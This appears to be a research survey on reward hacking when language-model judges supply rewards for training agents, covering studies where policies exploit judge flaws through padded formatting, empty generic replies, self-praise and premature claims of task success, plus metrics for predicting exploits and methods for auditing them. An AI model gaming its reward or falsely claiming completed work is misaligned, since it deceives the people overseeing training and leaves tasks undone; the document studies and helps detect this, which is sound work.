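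Searching responses for the reference answer is a crude test because it can miss correct answers that are worded differently. But missed paraphrases are unlikely to explain the large gap after training, because before training the gap ran the other way, with more responses containing the reference answer (8.0%) than GPT-4o accepted (5.3%). The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and invented background sections, but had not learned more facts.

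Su ran the same judge on the same answers five times. The share of answers it accepted varied by about one percentage point, and 95–97% of individual verdicts never changed, so a majority vote over repeated calls would not have removed the error.

In a further test, GPT-4o reformatted the untrained model's answers without being asked to change their content. The acceptance rate for these answers on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This is good evidence that formatting biases the judge, but not quite the proof Su takes it to be, because GPT-4o might have corrected some answers. The increase was larger when GPT-5, a stronger model, did the reformatting, which fits either explanation. Counting how often the reference answers appear after reformatting would help to separate the two.

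Only one of the 16 training runs behaved like this. Three other models trained on the same questions with the same judge and did not find the exploit. A judge can therefore have a serious flaw for many training runs before any policy exploits it, so a few runs without an exploit are weak evidence that the judge is safe.

Su then replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that tells the judge to check only whether the two answers mean the same thing. In many later runs, the problem did not return. The new prompt may well be better, but the exploit had appeared in only one run out of 16, so its absence could also be due to chance.

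### A training collapse

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a cruder failure. A policy was trained on reasoning problems with Qwen2.5-72B, a large general model, as the judge, which had a reference answer for every problem. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting policy surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only generic opening phrases, which the judge kept accepting.

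The researchers then tested many judges on five sets of problems, using ten replies with no useful content. They separately measured how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary answers.

| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty replies accepted, average | Empty replies accepted, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
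| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The first row shows how a judge can do well in an ordinary test and still fail as a reward. Before training, a policy seldom writes such empty replies, so they hardly affect the judge's score on a test of normal answers. Once training makes them common, they determine the judge's real error rate.

Using a larger model did not prevent false acceptances. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had good agreement and relatively few false acceptances, while the largest ones did worse. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's average false acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. These are all older models, and newer ones may reject such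 replies more reliably.

The last row also complicates the comparison between learned and prompted judges. Fine-tuning on 160,000 judged answers made the smaller Qwen model much harder to fool in this way, even though Qwen2.5-72B itself supplied the labels. Doing without task-specific labels is therefore not always an advantage, because the right labels can remove a general model's weakness. However, two other fine-tuned judges in the study still accepted many empty replies.

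A web agent is less likely to earn a reward with an empty reply, because its judge usually reads screenshots as well as text. A fixed rule can also reject attempts without an answer, as in OpenWebRL. But the judges that Su and Zhao and colleagues describe received the correct answer with every response, while a judge of tasks on live websites often has no reference answer.

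## Random errors, systematic errors and the ones a policy exploits

In Su's experiments, four models trained on the same questions with the same flawed judge, and only one learned to exploit the flaw. The outcome of training therefore depends both on how often a judge errs and on whether the policy can make an error more likely. The mathematics is simplest when the policy cannot do this.

### Errors at a constant rate

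Assume that a judge's false-positive rate (FPR) and false-negative rate (FNR) are the same for every attempt, whatever the agent did. If a policy truly succeeds in a share q of its attempts, its average reward is

q(1 − FNR) + (1 − q)FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)q.

The average judge reward is a linear function of the true success rate, with slope 1 − FPR − FNR, known as Youden's J. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, J is 0.7. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time then receives an average reward of 0.41, and one that succeeds 60% of the time receives 0.62. The errors shrink the gap between the two policies from 0.30 to 0.21 but don't change their order. This holds for any two policies as long as J is positive, so the policy with the highest judge reward also has the highest true success rate. If J is zero, the verdicts contain no information about success, and if it is negative, policies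 that fail more often receive more reward.

The error rates that researchers measured on fixed collections of runs give these values:

| Judge and test set | FPR | FNR | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager evaluator with GPT-4o, internal set | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, external set | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OSReward | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, OSReward's hard set | 0.83 | About 0.09 | About 0.08 |

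The last row is an estimate based on GPT-4o's accuracy on the hard set, where it accepts failed runs almost as often as successful ones. A policy would therefore learn very little from its verdicts on those runs.

Experiments with artificial errors mostly support the theory. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. The kind of error also mattered in a code-generation study that fixed J at 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

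A model can also improve when the theory predicts no learning. Completely random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same competition problems by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on a newer test. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the model had already seen the older problems. A rising benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the reward was informative.

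### Correcting for known error rates

Sumyk and Kosovan solved the same equation for true success and used the result as the reward for their desktop agent:

corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

The judge's verdict is 1 for accept or 0 for reject. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29. The judge accepts 90% of real successes, so the reward for a success averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1. It accepts 20% of failures, so the reward for a failure averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0. The rewards are therefore correct on average, although individual ones can still be wrong.

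The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks for applications on macOS, Windows and Linux. They used a third of them, with human success labels, to estimate the judge's error rates on each operating system. They used the rest for training with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a second model to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing attempts in a group.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
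| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (zero-shot) | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts, one model for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected reward, one model for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw verdicts, one model per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected reward, one model per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

With one model per system, the corrected reward raised success by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the zero-shot agent and 5.1 points over raw verdicts. With a single model for all systems, it outperformed raw verdicts by only about 1.6 points.

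### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The correction multiplies every verdict by 1/J and then subtracts FPR/J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so it cancels both steps when J is positive and the error rates are the same for the whole group.

If the judge accepts two attempts in a group of eight, raw verdicts give each accepted attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. The corrected rewards have a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.62, so an accepted attempt, with a corrected reward of 1.14, gets an advantage of (1.14 − 0.07)/0.62, or about +1.73. Rejected attempts still get −0.58, so the update is the same.

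Gupta and Joshi explain that a correction for GRPO therefore has to come after this normalization. They describe one that needs both error rates and becomes unstable as J approaches zero. Another needs only the false-negative rate, which a trainer can estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier. In one study with real verifiers on mathematics problems, such corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based reward. In a different study, the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, and the second correction failed even with the true error rates. No published study has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

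PPO doesn't normalize rewards within a group, so the correction can affect its updates. But Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that a linear rescaling makes no difference to policy-gradient methods in expectation. Their models for single systems each used one pair of error rates, so the correction only rescaled the rewards, yet those models gained the most. This makes it doubtful that removing bias explains the whole gain. Larger rewards can change the effective size of PPO's updates, and the negative reward for rejected attempts may also matter. The gain could also be due to chance, since the researchers report one success rate for each setup and don't report how much repeated training runs differ.

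### Errors that depend on what the agent does

If the error rates are constant and J is positive, reward hacking in Skalse and colleagues' sense is impossible, because the judge ranks every pair of policies correctly on average. The ranking can reverse only if the error rates depend on how a policy behaves. They did for the two blueberry policies, since the judge accepted none of the failures from the policy that sorted by price but most of the failures from the policy that wrote confident summaries.

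*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if, given the true outcome, it does not depend on the task or the response, and as systematic otherwise. Random errors occur at constant rates throughout training, but the rates of systematic errors can change because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

To compare random and systematic errors, the researchers trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker with deliberate errors. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

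Systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, and progress stalled because almost every answer earned the reward. When it accepted any response containing a chosen word, the result depended on the word. With a polite opening that the model could place before correct working, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an exact checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. With a word that tended to appear alongside program code with an invented result, accuracy fell to 0.6%.

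To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured each pattern's conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. It is positive if those responses are better than the others in their group. Together with how common the pattern was at the start, it largely accounted for the outcome:

| | Responses with the pattern are better than average | Responses with the pattern are worse than average |
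| --- | --- | --- |
| Common at the start | Progress stalls at a plateau | Performance collapses |
| Rare at the start | The pattern can spread and cause a plateau | The pattern tends to die out |

A web agent's neat final summary may belong in the left column, because agents that finish a task often write one. Claiming success without finishing the task belongs in the right column.

The overall error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the outcome. In one test, the researchers narrowed the range of accepted wrong answers so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the correct one. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the final result worse, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

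Policies do not learn to exploit every systematic error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors already present in a set of programming tests. The researchers measured which tasks had tests that accepted wrong programs, then trained a policy on them. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the errors raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly affected accuracy on held-out tests, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. Each error was specific to a particular task, so no single habit could exploit many of them. A web judge that misreads one shop's cart page would make a similar kind of error, while a judge that trusts confident summaries would reward a policy for writing them on every site.

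### Calibrated rates can go stale

Sumyk and Kosovan's correction depends on the error rates from their calibration tasks remaining valid during training, and they note that this may fail as the agent improves and reaches different screens. Suppose the true FPR rises to 0.5 but the trainer still uses 0.2. A failure then earns 0.5 × 1.14 − 0.5 × 0.29 ≈ 0.43 on average instead of 0. The correction uses only the verdicts and the old rates, so it cannot reveal the problem.

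A robotics study described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of drift. Better control raised a robot arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%, but the arm still sometimes left an object hovering over a tray instead of putting it down. The same vision-language judge accepted 31.1% of these hovering failures before the improvement and 50.0% afterwards, because more of them now occurred in a position it could not recognise as a failure. The researchers had not trained the controller on the judge's verdicts, so a judge's FPR can rise simply because an agent has fixed its more obvious mistakes.

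In addition to this drift, a policy trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's errors. In another study that Li and colleagues review, training a robot policy on a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 points but also raised the rate of handling the wrong object by 10.9 points. When the simulator supplied the success signal instead, wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

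A detector can also be calibrated on too few examples. In a third study, a coding agent tested its own success detector on 16 robot episodes. The detector later accepted 699 attempts, 91% of which were failures. The robot's low success rate may explain some of this, since even a stable false positive rate gives low precision when most attempts fail.

### Predicting which flaw a policy finds first

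A policy can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = p × FPR.

Here p is the share of the starting policy's attempts that contain a faulty pattern, and FPR is the share of attempts with that pattern that the judge accepts. Exposure multiplied by the number of attempts in a training step is the expected number of rewards for the pattern in that step.

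The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used 14 kinds of answers that contained no real solution, such as stray symbols or bare claims of being correct. Every judge had the correct answer for comparison. They measured how often each judge accepted each kind of answer on 471 problems.

The model almost never produced these patterns by itself (19 of 174,760 sampled responses), so the researchers seeded them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some replaced by faulty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three starting models and rotated these shares, so that the same pattern was rare in one model and common in another while the judge stayed the same.

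They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, the three starting models, and a hard and an easy problem set. Nine more runs used the other three judges on hard problems, and three control runs had no seeded patterns. Each run had 300 steps of 256 responses. They counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrongly accepted answers on evaluation problems rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

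Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest FPR in six runs and the highest starting frequency in two, but in five runs it had neither. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began, as expected if a policy needs a certain number of rewards for a pattern before it starts exploiting it. Policies had received between 234 and 804 rewards for these patterns by that point.

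The false positive rate (FPR) alone was much better at predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.937 in the main comparison, while exposure scored 0.974. Exposure's advantage was clearest when a common pattern competed with a rarer one that the judge accepted more often.

Six additional runs tested that competition directly. The researchers seeded only two patterns, which made up 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions about which pattern would be exploited first. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs, and exploitation began within the range of steps the researchers had recorded in advance.

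A judge's accuracy on normal answers can be a misleading guide to whether policies will exploit it. One judge, which other researchers had fine-tuned to check mathematics, reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the policy's normal answers, compared with 93.3% for its base model. Yet policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the base model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the base model.

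Exposure predicts only the first flaw a policy exploits. In six runs, another pattern later became established, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most attempts in a group contain the first pattern, the policy gains little by producing it again. A pattern that earns the reward more reliably can then take over if the policy still produces it occasionally.

The experiment shows that starting frequency matters, but the researchers set those frequencies. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were faulty, and control runs without seeded faults showed no exploitation. The study also covers only one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, and patterns the researchers already knew about. A web agent may not need seeding, because faults such as stopping early are already common, but its faults are harder to list and detect than an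 answer given without a solution.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

The model originally solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. Policies exploited a judge in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, but in none of the 12 on easy problems. The difference came largely from how strongly GRPO reinforced each faulty pattern that a judge accepted. The judges did not accept these patterns more often on hard problems.

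GRPO gives an accepted answer more weight when the judge accepts few others in its group. The vulnerable judges initially accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gives each accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. They accepted about 64% of answers to easy problems, which gives an advantage of about 0.7. Each wrongly accepted answer therefore had roughly 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones.

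An easy problem also gives the policy a more reliable way to earn the reward, which is to solve it. On average, GRPO encourages a faulty pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Lyu and colleagues account for this with a second score:

p(FPR − a) / √[a(1 − a)].

Here a is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. The score was slightly better than exposure at predicting whether a pattern would be exploited (0.993 compared with 0.974), mainly because it accounted for the lack of exploitation on easy problems. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different collections, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference between them.

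### Two faults in a web agent

In a hypothetical example, a web agent makes 256 attempts per training step, close to the 240 in an OpenWebRL batch. In 10% of them it claims success before finishing the task, and the judge accepts 30% of these claims. In another 1% it adds the right product to the cart in the wrong size. The cart page doesn't show the size, so the judge accepts 90% of these attempts.

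| Fault | Share of attempts | Accepted by the judge | Rewards per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premature claim of success | 10% | 30% | 7.7 |
| Wrong size | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |

The premature claim is more likely to spread first because it earns more than three times as many rewards as the wrong size, although an audit of the judge alone would rank the wrong size as the worse flaw.

Some evidence suggests that judges are vulnerable to false claims of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges tended to rate failed runs as more successful when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. If such verdicts were used as rewards, they would favour a false claim over an honest admission. On a second benchmark, where agents wrote no closing message, judges still missed false successes and tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of completion.

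The forecast also depends on how often the judge accepts the agent's other attempts. The next table applies Lyu and colleagues' second score to 256 attempts at tasks of different difficulty, assuming each fault's frequency and acceptance rate stay the same. A negative number means that GRPO discourages the fault on average.

| Share of all attempts accepted | Premature claim | Wrong size |
| --- | --- | --- |
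| 10% | +17.1 | +6.8 |
| 20% | +6.4 | +4.5 |
| 25% | +3.0 | +3.8 |
| 50% | −10.2 | +2.0 |

On hard tasks, where the judge accepts less than about 23% of attempts, the premature claim is a greater danger than choosing the wrong size. Above that rate, choosing the wrong size is the greater danger, and once the judge accepts more than 30% of attempts, the premature claim does worse than an average attempt. Choosing the wrong size does better than an average attempt at all of these acceptance rates.

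One of Lyu and colleagues' experiments came close to this situation. They blocked the pattern that had won an earlier run, and exposure predicted that a specific other pattern would replace it. The judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall. The predicted pattern did not spread, and a different one won.

Even if premature claims spread through the web agent's attempts, choosing the wrong size may later become the more common exploit. Suppose most attempts in a group end in a premature claim and the judge accepts about 30% of the group. Another premature claim then has no advantage on average, but an attempt with the wrong size still has one. A trainer who fixes only the premature claims could therefore encounter the wrong-size exploit later.

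### How soon a fault appears and how fast it spreads

Real successes can make a faulty pattern more common, but exposure accounts only for the rewards that the pattern earns through the judge's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines this effect using biases deliberately added to a judge.

The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The four features were specific words, a blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on instructions and on medical questions, for a total of eight runs. They recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the policy began to gain from the bonus without giving better answers.

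The policy exploited six of the eight biases, beginning between steps 68 and 478. The researchers call this aspect discoverability. They relate it to the odds ratio between the feature and a good answer during the first 60 steps:

odds of the feature in good answers / odds of the feature in other answers.

A ratio above 1 means that good answers contain the feature more often. In the three earliest cases, the ratios were 0.91 to 1.09 and exploitation began by step 116. In the two latest, both involving self-praise, the ratios were 0.53 and 0.57 and exploitation began after step 450. This is probably because training on good answers also reinforces features that often appear in them. The pattern is consistent, but it comes from only six runs with one small model. The researchers suspect that the policy didn't exploit the other two biases because it rarely produced the relevant feature.

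This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that patterns associated with correct answers can spread even if they are rare at first. It also points to a weakness in forecasts based only on the starting policy. A web agent learning to finish tasks may write more confident summaries because they accompany real successes. If the judge also accepts such summaries after failures, the agent will trigger that flaw more often as training continues, even though the judge has not changed.

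The researchers use "exploitability" to mean how quickly a bias spreads after the policy has found it. In five of the six cases, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format on the instruction tasks. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the format in only 66% of trials and each of the others in at least 95%. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 had little effect on how quickly the format spread, so the main constraint seems to have been the policy's ability to produce it.

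A web agent can easily write that an order is complete. It is harder for the agent to arrange a sequence of real pages that falsely suggests this, so that kind of exploit should spread more slowly, although a more capable agent would have less difficulty with it.

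## Reward hacking observed in web-agent training

Yang and colleagues observed reward hacking in OpenWebRL when they trained the same 4-billion-parameter web agent with each of three judges. Two of the judges gave similar, good results. With the third, the agent earned higher rewards in training but did substantially worse on test tasks.

### Three judges for one agent

The first judge was GPT-4.1. The second was a distilled judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts and explanations on 12,500 attempts. The third was Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model that they had not fine-tuned as a judge.

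The table gives the official success rates for the first two, alongside those of the agent before reinforcement learning.

| Judge in training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (demonstrations only) | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Distilled 8B judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

The averages are almost equal, but the results on individual benchmarks differ more. With the distilled judge, the agent passed about 31 fewer of the 595 WebVoyager tasks and 7 more of the 150 DeepShop tasks.

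Yang and colleagues plot training reward and success on Online-Mind2Web for the run with Qwen3-VL-8B, and call the result clear reward hacking. They give no figures for this run in the text or the results table, and they don't describe what the agent learned to do. The judge's prompt lets the judge count information that no screenshot shows if it is consistent with the screenshots and the action history. The agent could have exploited this by giving plausible but unsupported answers, or it could equally have learned to stop early.

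The higher training reward is weak evidence by itself, because a lenient judge gives more reward from the first attempt. In OSReward, the larger Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 53.7% of failed runs and nearly all successful ones. A judge with those error rates would give an agent that truly succeeds 40% of the time an average reward of about 0.72 before any training.

The lower test success is more informative, but GPT-4.1 scored that test. GPT-4.1 had also provided the rewards for one of the other two agents and the labels for the second agent's judge. Both agents were therefore trained to satisfy a judge similar to the test's scorer, which may account for part of their lead. The official scores, from GPT-4o and o4-mini, would give a fairer comparison, but the paper reports them only for the two successful runs.

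A stricter test would follow Skalse and colleagues' definition, in which the proxy and the true goal rank two policies in opposite orders. This requires the same judge to score both policies, but the training rewards come from different judges. They therefore don't show whether Qwen3-VL-8B would score the agent trained on its rewards higher than the one trained on GPT-4.1's. Scoring a few hundred attempts by each agent with all three judges, and having people review them, would answer this.

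Qwen3-VL-8B was evidently a poor reward model for this agent. The agent probably learned to exploit it, but this is not proven, because uninformative verdicts could also limit an agent's progress. A gap between reward and test success can also appear without a change of judge, as happened in the same project when the agent imitated only accepted attempts and when it trained three times on each batch.

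### How good the successful judges were

Yang and colleagues also tested the judges separately, on 500 attempts from different stages of training. The distilled judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of them and outperformed GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-32B and a 7-billion-parameter version of WebJudge. But the test used GPT-4.1's verdicts as the ground truth, so a mistake the distilled judge shared with GPT-4.1 would count as correct.

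The distilled judge looks less accurate when compared with human labels. On AgentRewardBench, its precision was 72.8%, so more than a quarter of the runs it accepted were failures. It recognised 72.5% of the real successes. A single GPT-4o call with the final screenshot has a slightly higher combined score in Yang and colleagues' own table (an F1 of 73.7 compared with 72.7), although they claim the best score for their judge. They consider their judge's result a lower bound, because the benchmark's runs came from different agents and lacked most of the browser messages that the judge normally reads.

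An agent can therefore improve according to other judges even when the judge it was trained with makes many errors on a benchmark. This fits the earlier finding that a policy exploits some flaws and never encounters others. The agent could still be using smaller exploits that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini all accept.

The researchers' manual inspection could not have revealed such exploits either, because it covered only failed attempts, and a hacked reward would be among the attempts the judge accepted. They examined 100 failures from several versions of the agent and attributed 51% to blocked or broken pages, 27% to reasoning and missing knowledge, 13% to misread pages or misplaced clicks, and 9% to unclear tasks or judge errors. The judge errors were successes that the judge had rejected.

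### Related cases and warnings

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a clearer case of reward hacking, though not with a web agent. A vision-language model received an instruction and observations of an assembly task, and returned a reward of 0 or 1. The environment separately recorded whether the agent had completed the assembly, so the evidence of hacking does not depend on any judge. The model's reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The model often gave a reward too early, and the agent learned to collect these false positives.

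Wording alone can also raise an agent's score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automatic optimiser did this by adding the judge's preferred vocabulary to every explanation, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

Hu and colleagues consider it an open problem to keep a judge reliable while a policy trains on its verdicts for a long time, but they are assessing the field, not reporting an observed case. The opportunity for hacking is common. Yang and colleagues list 12 other projects that train agents for websites or graphical interfaces, and five of them use models as judges, either for reinforcement learning or to select training data. Those five include PAE and WebGym, the only two on the list that trained on the open web. UI-TARS-2, which trained an agent in a computer-use sandbox, combined several kinds of judge. These choices of reward made hacking possible,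 but showing whether it happened would require an audit of the runs each project accepted.

The same caution applies to the Universal Verifier's low false-positive rates, because they don't measure how accurately it would judge a policy trained on its verdicts.

### When a good result is evidence against hacking

Learning and reward hacking both raise the judge's reward, so a rising reward doesn't help distinguish them. Higher success on new tasks is better evidence of learning if the training judge doesn't also score those tasks, and better still if a program determines success.

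*OpAgent* includes both a circular evaluation and a stronger test. Its developers at Ant Group based the reward partly on a version of WebJudge that rated how fully the agent completed each task, how accurately it selected page elements and how efficiently it worked. Simple rules added small penalties for steps with no useful effect. Neither part of the reward used a reference answer.

The circular test covered tasks on 87 live websites that were not in the training data. The average score of a 72-billion-parameter agent rose from 2.01 to 3.56 out of 5 after training, but WebJudge supplied both the training reward and these scores. The averages exclude runs that WebJudge marked as blocked, 12 for the original model and 10 for the trained one, so they may not cover exactly the same tasks.

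A developer can easily end up using the same judge to train an agent and to evaluate it. Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to score their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, and they also recommend it as a possible reward model for reinforcement learning. A developer who trains on WebJudge's verdicts needs another way to score that benchmark.

The stronger test used WebArena, which determines success with its own checks rather than WebJudge. A 32-billion-parameter agent trained with the same kind of reward completed 38.1% of tasks in at least one of five attempts, up from 27.4% before training. Its single-attempt success rate rose by 8.1 percentage points. The agent must therefore have learned something useful from WebJudge's verdicts.

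The agent was trained on the test tasks, although without access to their answers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on new tasks, but it is still good evidence about the reward. Success rose from 8.2% to 42.3% on the map website but by only 3.5 to 9.3 points on the other four sites, possibly because the agent corrected one habit on the map site.

Hacking could still have occurred alongside the real improvement. The developers report results after 80 training steps, which would not show whether performance had peaked earlier and then declined. They could have measured hacking by running WebArena's checks on the training attempts and comparing the results with WebJudge's verdicts. The project's better-known score of 71.6% on WebArena isn't evidence either way, because it comes from a system of four modules, three of which run on Gemini 3 Pro and the fourth on a model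 trained only by imitation.

In contrast, *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to test the agent but not to reward it. During reinforcement learning, a program compared each proposed action with a known good action from a successful run. An exact match earned 1.0, an essentially correct action 0.7, the right type of action with a wrong key detail 0.3, and anything else 0. According to WebJudge running on GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate on Online-Mind2Web rose from 59.4% after imitation learning to 66.4% after reinforcement learning.

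This gain is less suspicious than one measured by the judge that supplied the reward, because the agent could not learn from GPT-4o's verdicts during reinforcement learning. But the success rates still depend on how lenient GPT-4o is as a judge. The researchers also acknowledge that the reward is only a proxy, and it gives too little credit to valid routes that differ from the recorded one.

Liu and colleagues' choice of judge for another benchmark, WebTailBench, shows how an evaluation can unintentionally become more lenient. They reexamined every run that the benchmark's original judge had rejected, looking for real successes. In about 42% of the wrongful rejections they found, the evidence was in the page's DOM but not in the screenshots. In 37%, the judge had overlooked screenshots, and in 21% it had reasoned badly. They then switched to a judge that also reads the DOM. These are sensible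 reasons to switch, but correcting wrongful rejections can only raise the success rate. Determining whether the new judge is more accurate overall also requires checking the runs it accepts.

A model-based reward can also help on desktop tasks. In *LiteGUI*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent partly on how well its actions matched human-verified ones. Adding a strong model's score for the quality of the agent's plan raised average success from 11.84% to 13.24% on OSWorld and from 60.58% to 63.13% on their own benchmark of 160 Ubuntu tasks. They measured success by running the agent in live environments and did not count the planning score. The gains are small, and the verified actions probably limited how much reward the agent could get by exploiting the planning score alone.

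### Detecting hacking during training

A trusted check of task success that is kept out of the reward can detect reward hacking before training ends. On self-hosted sites, a program can inspect the result of each task, while on live sites people can review a sample. The training team runs the check on the same tasks at regular intervals and compares the results with the judge's reward. If the reward keeps rising while the success rate on the check stays flat or falls, the agent is probably exploiting the judge.

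The reward and the gold result should come from the same attempts. If the reward comes from training tasks and the gold result from a harder benchmark, a gap between them may only reflect the difference in difficulty. The team should also keep some checked tasks for the end. If it uses the gold check to choose the best version of the agent, that version's score on the tasks used to choose it will be somewhat too high.

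A program that checks an agent's work in a test shop can't detect every exploit on live sites. An agent may complete tasks correctly in the test shop but learn that vague answers satisfy the judge on restaurant websites, so people still need to review live runs.

Tracking the judge's false-positive rate at each stage of training shows whether it is accepting a larger share of failed runs. This requires labels for rejected runs as well as accepted ones. If the rate rises, the agent may be exploiting the judge, or it may only have stopped making obvious mistakes, like the robot arm discussed earlier. A control agent trained with program-checked rewards can help separate these explanations. If the judge's false-positive rate rises just as much on its runs, exploitation is a less likely cause.

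Reviewers need to sample from all the agent's attempts, not only those used to update it. OpenWebRL discards groups of attempts with identical rewards, so it drops a task from the training batch when the agent fools the judge in all five attempts. A review of that batch would miss the most successful exploits.

Changes in an agent's behaviour during training can help a team decide when to check for reward hacking. In OpenWebRL's main run, the agent's average number of steps fell from 14.0 to 8.9 over 80 iterations. The agent may have become more efficient, and its higher test scores support that explanation. But stopping before the task is complete, which was the most common reason for false acceptances in OSReward, can also lower the step count.

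### Auditing accepted runs

A judge can agree with people on most runs while its accuracy on the runs it accepts remains uncertain. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), people checked 50 verdicts by GPT-4.1-mini on web agents' outputs and agreed with 48. The judge, which had access to the correct answers, accepted only seven outputs, and one of those was wrong (14%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 51%). The audit supports using the judge to compare averages, as the researchers conclude, but it is too small to show how many false successes the judge would reward in training.

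An audit for reward hacking should therefore include many accepted runs from different stages of training. In the invented example below, reviewers examine two random samples of 100 accepted runs on the same tasks, one from early in training and one from late. The acceptance rates come from the judge's verdicts on all attempts.

| | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False successes among 100 accepted runs | 10 | 30 |
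| 95% confidence interval for their share | About 6–17% | About 22–40% |
| Share of all attempts that the judge accepts | 40% | 60% |
| Accepted real successes, as a share of all attempts | 36% | 42% |

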